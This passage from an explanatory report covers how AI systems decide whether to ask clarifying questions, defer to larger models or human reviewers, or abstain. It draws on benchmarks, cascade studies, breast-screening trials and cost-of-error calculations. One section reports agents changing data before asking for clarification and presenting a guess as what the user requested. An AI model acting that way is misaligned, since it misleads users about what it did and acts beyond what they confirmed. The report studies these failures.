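| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% | 95% |
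| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% | 97% |
| Search program, ten steps deep | 99.8% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting finding is that solving a problem and recognizing what information it lacks are partly separate skills. Gemini solved at least one version of every logic problem when given the missing fact, but it picked a correct question to ask for only 37% of them. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, since the answers were true or false.

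*QuestBench* is also easier than real use because it supplies a list of questions to choose from. In a conversation, a model has to decide whether to ask at all and then generate the question itself.

### How often agents ask, and whether it helps

An agent, a model that carries out a task through many actions, can do a lot of work based on a wrong assumption. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks that agents could usually complete, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts.

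| Model and tasks | Runs with a question | Completed without the tool | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, office and web tools | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, office and web tools | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, office and web tools | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, code repair | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code repair | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, code repair | 0% | 73% | 72% |

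On the tool tasks, Sonnet gained as much as GPT-5.2 with fewer questions. In runs where the models asked questions, Sonnet averaged 1.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7. The wording of a request also affected whether agents detected missing information. Replacing a file name with "the file" could be worse than deleting the name, because agents confidently picked a file.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about the user's time. Over 300 runs, it asked 124 questions when the user was a "busy executive", 186 when the prompt didn't mention the user's time, and 266 when the user was a supervisor waiting to help. The share of intermediate goals it reached rose by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 percentage points respectively. The 62 extra questions in the second setting therefore added about 0.11 points each, and the next 80 added about 0.03 each. A sentence about the user's time can thus roughly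 control how readily the model asks questions.

The value of a reply also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing detail at set points in a task, whether or not they had asked. On tool tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 78% of the time when the detail came a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, compared with 40% when it never came. Timing had a weaker effect when the missing detail was a data source, and a late reply still helped on code repair. The samples were small, with only 18 pairings of model and task for the unclear goals.

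Late replies also waste tokens. When the missing detail arrived nine tenths of the way through a code repair task, agents took about ten actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken, compared with fewer than one when it arrived at the start. If the model rereads 50,000 tokens for each action, ten actions cost $4 on Fable 5.2, without any discount for repeated text. Asking one question early adds one such turn, which costs $0.40, and takes some of the user's time. When the choice was left to the model, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 first asked about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

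An agent can't always ask at the start, because some gaps appear only once it begins work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five such gaps in each task. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. The table shows results for the database tasks, again with three attempts.

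| Model | Passed with every detail supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |

The test is hard to pass because an agent has to resolve every gap. If an agent finds each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the gaps in a task with four of them only 14% of the time. On code repair, no model passed more than 10% of tasks when it had to ask.

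Later studies found that agents still act before asking. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents changed data before seeking clarification in 39% of 495 runs with an ambiguous request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined successful runs in which the user's request could refer to more than one item on a website. In 38 of 44 such runs by two of the models, the agent did not find out which item the user meant. An ordinary success rate counts these guesses as successes, even though the agent presents a guess as what the user asked for.

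Asking more questions won't fix every failure on a vague request. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users rephrase 74 computer tasks in their own words, which cut average completion across nine models from 69% to 44%. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got it wrong. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss.

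All these studies used simulated users or no users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped work, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The data don't show how many of those questions were necessary.

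### Needless questions

An agent that asks about everything rarely acts on a wrong assumption, but it takes up the time it was meant to save the user. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks for the user: the interruption, the wait while work stops, and a loss of trust. In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the rate of unnecessary clarification ranged from 2.6% to 17.3% across models.

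Prompting alone may not get a model to ask for clarification at the right times. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. When a prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. When a prompt made it ask every time, its answers overlapped less with the reference answers than when it never asked.

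They then trained the model to weigh a question by what the reply contributes. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer *y*\* with and without the user's reply *u*, given the rest of the conversation *h*:

$$\text{gain} = \ln P(y^*\mid h,u) - \ln P(y^*\mid h)$$

If the reply raises this probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is 1.39. If the reply leaves it unchanged, the gain is zero. The system also receives a separate reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one.

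After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the questions in the data set were ambiguous, so out of every 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. About 60% of its requests would be needless.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much an error costs. Suppose each ambiguous question has a 60/40 split, and each request costs the user $0.13. Without needless requests, asking beats guessing only if an error costs more than about $0.32. Including them raises that threshold to about $0.81. The penalty in this training is fixed, so a developer with less patient users would have to retrain the model with a larger one.

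## When should a system pass a question to a person or a larger model?

If the user can't supply what the model lacks, a larger model or an expert might. Both cost more than a first attempt by a small model, and the expert costs far more than any model. At the prices given earlier, five minutes of an expert's time costs nearly 3,000 times as much as an answer from GPT-6 Astra.

### Cascades with two thresholds

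A cascade sends each question to its cheapest model first. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, give each model two thresholds, φ for deferring and a lower one, ξ, for abstaining. If Φ is the model's confidence in its answer, the system

$$\begin{cases}\text{answers} & \text{if } \Phi > \varphi\\ \text{passes the question on} & \text{if } \xi \le \Phi \le \varphi\\ \text{abstains} & \text{if } \Phi < \xi\end{cases}$$

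With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.3, the small model would answer at a confidence of 0.9 and pass the question on at 0.5. At 0.2, the whole system would abstain without running the larger model. The last model in the chain has only the abstention threshold.

This rule keeps the hardest questions away from the strongest model. It can work because the same questions tend to be hard for small and large models, so the larger model would often have abstained too. Zellinger and colleagues checked this by predicting a large model's abstentions from the confidence of smaller ones. The predictions could often be precise, but only if they covered a small share of the large model's abstentions.

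In one illustration, the large model abstains on 30% of questions. The small model abstains early on a fifth of those questions, which make up four-fifths of its early abstentions. The system therefore stops early on 7.5% of all questions, including 1.5% that the large model would have answered. If stopping early takes a tenth as much compute as running the large model, total compute falls by 6.75%.

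They then compared cascades that could abstain early with cascades in which only the last model could abstain. The table shows averages over 16 pairs of models. The overall loss adds up errors, cost and abstentions under many weightings. Changes in abstention are in percentage points, and the other changes are relative.

| Test | Cost | Errors | Abstentions | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | −4.1% | −6.8% | +3.7 | −1.2% |
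| MedMCQA (medical exams) | −11.1% | −1.6% | +2.2 | −1.9% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | −15.2% | −3.2% | +3.0 | −3.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7.5% | −1.4% | +2.0 | +2.0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −19.7% | −2.4% | +2.5 | −1.7% |
| XSum (summaries) | −20.3% | −14.6% | +11.0 | −7.3% |
| Average | −13.0% | −5.0% | +4.1 | −2.2% |

The 5.0% reduction in errors is relative. The average error rate fell from 13.7% to 13.0%, while abstentions rose from 18.1% to 22.1%. If the error rate is a share of all questions, as it is in the paper's loss function, about 16.7% of the answers given were wrong in both cases, so the cascades made fewer errors because they answered fewer questions. If we ignore the compute saved, this trade is worthwhile when an error is at least about six times as bad as an abstention.

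XSum also contributes a lot to the averages. Without it, the average reductions are 11.5% in cost, 3.1% in errors and 1.2% in overall loss. The gains were largest when cost was weighted heavily and abstentions were penalized lightly.

On TriviaQA, the extra abstentions outweighed the savings, mostly because of two pairs that start with GPT-4o mini. The pair with GPT-4o as the larger model had a 16.9% higher loss. On GSM8K, one pair of Qwen models did 11.8% worse. With ideal thresholds, early abstention could never do worse than the ordinary cascade, because setting the first model's abstention threshold to zero makes the two identical. The likely cause is therefore poor tuning, since Zellinger and colleagues set the thresholds on only about 300 examples.

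Early abstention can also mislead the user. "I don't know" suggests that the system has tried, when it never ran its best model. A more accurate reply would offer to look further.

A model can also hand over a question partway through its answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model uses signals such as token entropy to estimate, as it writes, its chance of eventually succeeding. At each step, it either continues or defers to a stronger model. This decision is related to Wald's sequential test, with the model's own output in place of repeated samples.

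*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) adds a human expert after the small and larger models in a cascade. The system uses 100 graded answers to estimate the probability that a new answer is right and the uncertainty of that estimate. It passes the question from the small model to the larger one when the probability is low, and to the expert when the estimate is too uncertain. But the rule sets no minimum probability for the larger model's answers, so the system could release one that is probably wrong if the estimate is precise.

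### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention. When a question goes to a person, the penalty should depend on how well that person will do. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for training a system to take this into account. Their example is a melanoma detector that is often wrong about non-pigmented melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the model should diagnose those cases itself, even when it is uncertain. They also prove that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the person does equally well on every question.

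Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if reviews are free and all errors are equally bad, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Reviews usually cost something. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right, *q* the person's, *E* the price of an error and *H* the price of a review. Deferring is cheaper when

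$$H + (1-q)E < (1-p)E, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q - p > \frac{H}{E}$$

Suppose a review costs $5 and an error costs $50. Passing a case to a person then saves money on average only if the person is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the model to be right. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of case and assumes that either the model or the person must decide each one.

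| Kind of case | Model right | Person right | Cost of model's answer | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 97% | $2.50 | $6.50 |
| Hard for both | 60% | 55% | $20 | $27.50 |
| Person has extra records | 80% | 98% | $10 | $6 |

The system should defer only the cases where the person has records the model lacks. A rule based on the model's confidence alone would first defer the cases that are hard for both the model and the person, because the model's confidence is lowest on those.

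If the system can also abstain at a price of *A*, deferral must cost less than abstaining, which requires *H* + (1 − *q*)*E* < *A*. With abstention priced at $0.50, as earlier, a $5 review never meets this condition. Paying for human review makes sense when going without an answer is expensive, as it often is in medicine.

Estimating *q* requires a record of how the person has done on similar cases. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier on such records by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. If *y* is the right answer and *m* is the expert's, the loss on each training example is

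$$-\ln P(y) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\ln P(\text{defer})$$

The first term rewards the classifier for putting probability on the right answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right.

Training the classifier first and adding a deferral rule afterwards can waste the classifier's capacity. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, but that group's pattern is too complex for a simple classifier, which could learn only the smaller group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may learn neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert.

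*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls this the single-stage approach. A two-stage approach keeps the model fixed and trains only the deferral rule. Developers who use a large model through its provider's interface usually have to use the two-stage approach. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, suggest choosing experts to suit the model instead. For a maths system, they would test candidates only on problems that need ingenuity, because a brilliant mathematician may be careless with routine problems that the model can already solve.

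### What a person costs compared with a model

Suppose an expert review costs $5, or two and a half minutes at the rate given earlier, and a model answer costs $0.01. Avoiding one review per hundred questions saves an average of $0.05 per question, enough for five extra samples on every question. If the system would otherwise defer ten of every hundred questions and draws extra samples only for those ten, the same saving pays for 50 extra samples on each.

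Extra samples save money only if the answers the system releases because of them are accurate enough. If a review costs $5, the reviewer is always right and an error costs $50, an answer released without review must be more than 90% likely to be right. Unanimous samples don't guarantee that, since the model may repeat the same error in every sample.

Zellinger and Thomson's results show how much money a good confidence score can save when a model defers to a person. They gave reasoning models 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and deferred the questions with the longest reasoning traces to a hypothetical expert. Deferring 7.5% of questions cut Qwen3-235B's error rate on the rest from 2.8% to about 1%. At $5 a review, that costs $37.50 per hundred questions and prevents about 1.9 errors, or $20 per error avoided, compared with about $180 if questions were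 deferred at random. Qwen's own answers to all hundred questions cost $0.95.

DeepSeek R1's error fell from 5.8% to about 3% when the system deferred 20% of questions. For OpenAI's o3, trace length did not identify the errors, so deferring the questions with the longest traces did not improve accuracy. At o3's 3.8% error rate, deferring those questions would cost about $130 per error avoided, close to the cost of deferring at random.

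They also tried putting a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model, DeepSeek. Llama could answer the question, pass it to DeepSeek or send it straight to the expert. When Llama handled 60% of questions without DeepSeek, average delay fell by 37% and model cost by 46%, but average accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. This saves about $0.04 of compute and 33 seconds per question. If a user whose time is worth $30 an hour is waiting, those seconds are worth another $0.27. With about five more errors per hundred questions, the combined saving outweighs the extra errors only if an error costs less than about $6.

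The time saving was smaller than a simple calculation would predict. Llama answered the easy questions, so those that reached DeepSeek had longer traces than average. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag.

### When reviewers are scarce

They assume the expert answers instantly, but reviewers have other work. If a user has to stop and wait ten minutes for a review, the lost time costs another $5 at $30 an hour, which doubles the cost of deferring.

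In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy when deferred questions join a queue. Each deferred question needs a review, has to wait for it, and may delay the questions behind it. The best policy is therefore to defer when the model's accuracy is below a threshold that falls as the queue grows.

Their main experiments had the same proportions as a $5 review, a $20 error and a charge of $0.60 for each round that a question waits. The reviewers finish a question in 35% of rounds. If reviews were immediate, the system should defer answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. With a queue, the threshold is easiest to calculate for the last question of the day, which can't delay any later ones. If *b* questions are already waiting, it is

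$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{5 + 0.60\,(b+0.65)/0.35}{20}$$

The threshold is 69% with an empty queue, 44% with three questions waiting and 9% with seven. Earlier in the day, it never exceeds 69%.

A user who asks at a busy time may therefore get a machine answer to a question that the system would have sent to an expert an hour earlier. Saketos and colleagues' system can only answer or defer. If it could also abstain, it would not have to give a 50% guess when its reviewers were busy.

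The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, but it gets labels only for deferred questions, after the review. If a few lucky early results make a confidence level look safe, the system stops deferring at that level and gets no more labels there to correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so the system defers more until it has enough labels.

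How much this matters depends on the confidence score. The score used was agreement among 20 samples, which was informative on two sets of maths problems but almost useless on MedMCQA. There, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 samples agreed. A rule that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right was competitive on the maths problems, but on MedMCQA it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning method.

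### Reviewers make mistakes too

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Zellinger and Thomson make the same assumption, but warn that people may do worse on the questions a model defers. In their Qwen example, the model had got about a quarter of the deferred questions wrong. An expert with the same error rate would add $37.50 to the cost of a hundred questions without reducing the number of errors.

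Breast screening shows how large reviewer error can be. In about 258,000 Danish mammograms, the first radiologist caught 63.7% of cancers, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. Two radiologists, with arbitration when they disagreed, caught 73.9%, so even this more expensive process missed about a quarter.

Reviewers may also defer to the machine. Suppose that a reviewer adopts the model's answer without independent thought in a share *s* of cases. The review then raises the chance of a right answer by only (1 − *s*)(*q* − *p*), and deferring pays when

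$$(1-s)(q-p) > \frac{H}{E}$$

In the earlier table, the person with extra records was 18 percentage points more likely to be right than the model. If that person accepts the model's answer without checking it half the time, the gain falls to 9 points. When an error costs $50, that saves an average of $4.50 per question, which is less than the $5 cost of the review. Hiding the model's answer until the person has decided would prevent this, but it would also remove any help the answer might have given.

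### The Swedish mammography trial

The best field evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this procedure or to AI-supported reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

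A person read every examination, and the AI determined only whether a second person read it too. Its score measures the likelihood of cancer, not the likelihood that the software is wrong. The trial therefore tested using cancer risk to choose which examinations get a second reading, which is related to deferral but differs from letting a model answer the cases where its confidence is high.

The table covers the AI-supported group in the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women.

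| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI-supported group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the control group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. If a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, and costs $120 an hour, each reading costs $2.40. AI support would therefore have saved about $2.20 per woman, before the cost of the software.

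Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, occurred in 1.55 women per thousand with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12% difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the trial had set a limit of 20% more in advance. The result is good evidence that AI-supported screening didn't do much harm by this measure, and weaker evidence that it reduced interval cancers.

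The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the allocation of readings. Radiologists also saw the risk score for every examination, and the software marked suspicious areas on those scoring 8 or more. Those marks could explain some of the extra cancers found.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly because radiologists tend to follow the software. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. They also told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 189 of the 490 women flagged this way, of whom 136 had cancer. But Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the software could grow if studies keep finding it safe.

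*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send an examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, but it still required both radiologists to read every examination.

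Programmes outside trials report similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand screenings with AI, while the reading workload fell by 33.5%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per thousand with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomised the women, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

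### Could some examinations go unread?

The Swedish figures also give a rough idea of full deferral, in which the AI would clear low-risk examinations and pass only the rest to radiologists. Leaving examinations scored 1 to 7 unread would have saved another 30,464 readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found, or 2.5%. At $2.40 a reading, reading this group cost about $12,000 for each cancer found, compared with about $500 for examinations scored 8 or 9. Whether to keep reading the low-risk examinations therefore depends on how much it is worth to avoid missing a cancer.

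A Norwegian sample points to a similar loss. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 26 of the 949 cancers that radiologists found at screening (2.7%) had scores of 1 to 7. Across screen-detected and interval cancers together, 26 had the lowest score, and 23 of these were interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening either. Some of these may not have been visible yet, so a person reading the low-scoring examinations would not necessarily have found them.

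A system that decides cases on its own needs an uncertainty score that ranks its errors above its correct answers. Albzour and Lam (2026) tested this on 917 images of cervical cells in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*. Averaging two models halved the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) compared with the better single model. The share of images that the system could classify without an error rose from 18.3% to 72.8%, but this required running a second model.

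But the average was worse calibrated, and when both had to classify every image, it missed 14 abnormal ones and the single model missed 10. Albzour and Lam found the error-free shares from the test results, so a clinic could not have known beforehand where to set the threshold. About 74% of the images were abnormal, while most slides in real screening are normal, so a clinic would have to measure the error rate again on its own patients before leaving any slides unread.

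## At what cost of error does extra checking pay for itself?

Whether to leave low-risk mammograms unread depends on how much it is worth to avoid missing a cancer. A developer faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether to pay for ten samples, a verifier or a longer reasoning trace. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put every cost of an answer into dollars so that developers can compare them. The average cost per question is

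$$C + L\,t + E\,e + A\,a$$

Here *C* is the cost of computation, *t* is the delay in seconds, *e* is the share of all questions that the system gets wrong, and *a* is the share on which it abstains. The prices of latency (*L*), error (*E*) and abstention (*A*) are what the user would pay to save one second, avoid one wrong answer and avoid one missing answer, respectively. By "user", Zellinger and Thomson mean the organisation that deploys the system, which is often not the person who reads the answer.

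The costs of errors and delays differ widely between uses. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs more than $100, while a minute's delay may cost only $1. In an online shop's search engine, an error might cost $1, but a delay of a tenth of a second matters because slow websites drive customers away.

Chow's rule compares *E* with *A* once the system has an answer and knows how likely it is to be right. The sum above also covers the cost of finding that out. If a check adds Δ*C* to the cost of computation, Δ*t* to the delay and Δ*a* to the abstention rate, and lowers the error rate by Δ*e*, it pays for itself when

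$$E > \frac{\Delta C + L\,\Delta t + A\,\Delta a}{\Delta e}$$

### Reasoning models and cascades

Zellinger and Thomson compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long, but they made far fewer errors. If delay costs nothing, they report in their abstract, reasoning models become the better choice once an error costs more than $0.01. In their results section, they give that threshold as $0.20.

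The higher figure fits their other numbers better. They say a reasoning model costs $0.01 to $0.10 per question, and an ordinary model costs at most a tenth as much, so reasoning adds at least $0.009. If an error costs $0.01, reasoning would have to fix about 90 wrong answers per 100 questions to justify the added cost.

Zellinger and Thomson also consider a user whose time is worth $10 a minute, or $600 an hour, for whom they give a break-even price of error of $10 in their introduction and $100 in their results. The practical advice for most work is the same with either figure. If someone paid $30 an hour needs five minutes to redo a task after an error, the error costs $2.50, well above $0.20. They therefore recommend that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available.

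The next test was whether trying a smaller model first would save money. With no charge for delay, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B usually did better alone than at the end of a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. This threshold rose to $10 when delay cost $0.50 a minute, and to $1,000 at $10 a minute, because the smaller models answered faster.

One cascade was an exception. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B when each worked alone, yet putting it in front of Qwen beat Qwen alone in most scenarios, even with errors priced at up to $10,000. Zellinger and Thomson explain this with a formula for a cascade's error rate:

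$$e = (1-d)\,e_s + d\,e_b + \text{Cov}(D, W_b) - \text{Cov}(D, W_s)$$

The small and big models have error rates $e_s$ and $e_b$, and the cascade sends a share *d* of questions to the big model. *D* is 1 when a question is sent to the big model, and $W_s$ and $W_b$ are 1 when the small and big models are wrong. The last term is large when the small model hands over the questions it would have got wrong.

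Suppose a small model would get 30 of 100 questions wrong, a big model would get 4 wrong, and a cascade passes 40 of the questions from the small model to the big one. If the cascade picks those 40 at random, it makes about 20 errors. If the 40 include 28 of the questions the small model would get wrong and all 4 that the big model would, it makes only 6. Llama 3.1 405B was unusually good at judging its own answers, and this mattered more than its accuracy.

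The result is less certain when errors are expensive. The cascades were tested on 250 questions, so when an error costs $10,000, one extra error raises the average cost per question by $40, far more than any difference in computing cost. The ranking could therefore depend on one or two questions. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have made its self-checks look better than they were, though Zellinger and Thomson expect this effect to be small because the grader had the reference answers.

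### What does a medical error cost?

To use the formula, someone has to estimate *E*. Zellinger and Thomson work through medical diagnosis as an example and describe the result as about $1,000, but their calculation gives $333:

$$\$500{,}000 \times \frac{2/3 \times 1/100{,}000}{1/100} \approx \$333$$

The $500,000 is roughly the average payout in a malpractice lawsuit. A doctor faces a lawsuit about once every 100,000 diagnoses, and about two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error. Zellinger and Thomson assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, which would mean that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit.

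The price of an error depends heavily on the assumed error rate. Zellinger and Thomson based that rate on an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year, adjusted for people who get several diagnoses. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the price of an error would fall to $67, because the same lawsuits would be spread over more errors. By this method, doctors who made more mistakes would seem to have less reason to check each diagnosis.

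The calculation also leaves out harm to patients who never sue. If one error in 100 caused $100,000 of such harm, the average cost of an error would rise by $1,000, which is itself three times the original estimate.

### A worked example with abstention

Zellinger and Thomson include a price of abstention in their formula, but none of the systems in their experiments could abstain. The figures below are illustrative and compare a plain answer with a system that draws ten samples and abstains when they disagree too much.

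| | Plain answer | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $0.002 | $0.02 |
| Right | 80% | 74% |
| Wrong | 20% | 6% |
| Abstained | 0% | 20% |

Sampling costs an extra $0.018 per question and prevents 14 errors per hundred questions. If abstentions cost nothing, it would pay for itself once an error cost more than about $0.13. But users do lose something when they get no answer. Suppose the system's "I don't know" comes with a link to a page that has the answer, and the user needs six seconds to find it. At $30 an hour, that costs $0.05. A user who has to search for a full minute loses $0.50. The break-even prices of error are then

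$$\frac{0.018 + 0.20 \times 0.05}{0.14} = \$0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.018 + 0.20 \times 0.50}{0.14} \approx \$0.84$$

In the second case, withheld answers cost an average of $0.10 per question, more than five times the cost of the extra computation. A developer would therefore gain more from making abstentions less costly to the user than from making sampling cheaper. Adding a useful link lowers the break-even price from $0.84 to $0.20, whereas free computation would lower it only to $0.71.

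The ten-sample system is also worth using only up to a certain cost of error. If an abstention costs $0.50 and an error costs more than about $6.33, a program that always replied "I don't know" would cost less than the ten-sample system, which still answers 6% of questions wrongly. If an abstention costs $0.05, the limit is only $0.33. A developer whose errors cost more than these limits needs a stricter threshold or a better check.

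Delay can matter as much as abstention. If the system runs the samples one after another, nine more runs of two seconds each add 18 seconds of waiting, at a cost of $0.15. This raises the two break-even prices to $1.27 and $1.91.

The example also assumes that sampling catches most errors. If the model repeated most of its mistakes in every sample, the system might withhold the same 6 right answers per hundred questions but only 2 wrong ones. At $0.50 per abstention, sampling would then save money only if an error cost more than $2.90, and it would never save money if it caught no errors.

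### The same example at late-2026 prices

The next table keeps the error and abstention rates from the example but uses current list prices from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Each run has 100 input and 50 output tokens, except in the last row. Real error rates would differ between models, so the table shows only the effect of price.

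| Model | Cost of nine more samples | Break-even, abstention at $0.05 | Break-even, abstention at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0003 | $0.07 | $0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.006 | $0.12 | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.013 | $0.16 | $0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.025 | $0.25 | $0.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 output tokens | $0.37 | $2.69 | $3.34 |

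Fable costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku, but when an abstention costs $0.50, using Fable raises the break-even cost of an error by only about a quarter. The number of tokens matters more. When each run includes a reasoning trace, computation becomes the largest cost, and it is hard to justify drawing ten samples to prevent an error that costs a dollar or two.

A single reasoning trace is easier to justify. A thousand reasoning tokens cost $0.04 on Fable or Astra. If spending that on each answer corrects 10 answers in a hundred, it pays for itself once an error costs more than $0.40. Zellinger and Thomson's advice to use a strong model therefore still holds for most human work, even though Astra's output price is five times the $8 per million tokens they paid for o3 in June 2025.

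### Are checks getting cheaper?

The answer depends on whether a developer keeps the same level of performance or keeps moving to the best model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between providers. They had only 13 data points for the software benchmark, too few to rule out the possibility that its cost did not fall.

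These falls are smaller than some earlier estimates. *AI inference price trends*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses data up to early 2025 and estimates that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and level of performance. It compares prices per token, so its figures don't account for newer models using more tokens per answer.

That increase can be large. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The last row of the table above assumes a 20-fold increase, from 50 output tokens to 1,000.

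Partly for this reason, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as earlier levels of performance became cheaper. This range is rough because only a handful of models set a new record on each benchmark.

If an abstention in the worked example costs $0.50 and prices fall 5 to 10 times over a year, the break-even price would drop from $0.84 to about $0.73 for a developer who keeps the same performance. For one who always buys the newest model, it would rise to between $1.10 and $3.03 if the error and abstention rates stayed the same. In practice the newer model should make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer errors for extra samples to catch and raises the break-even price further.

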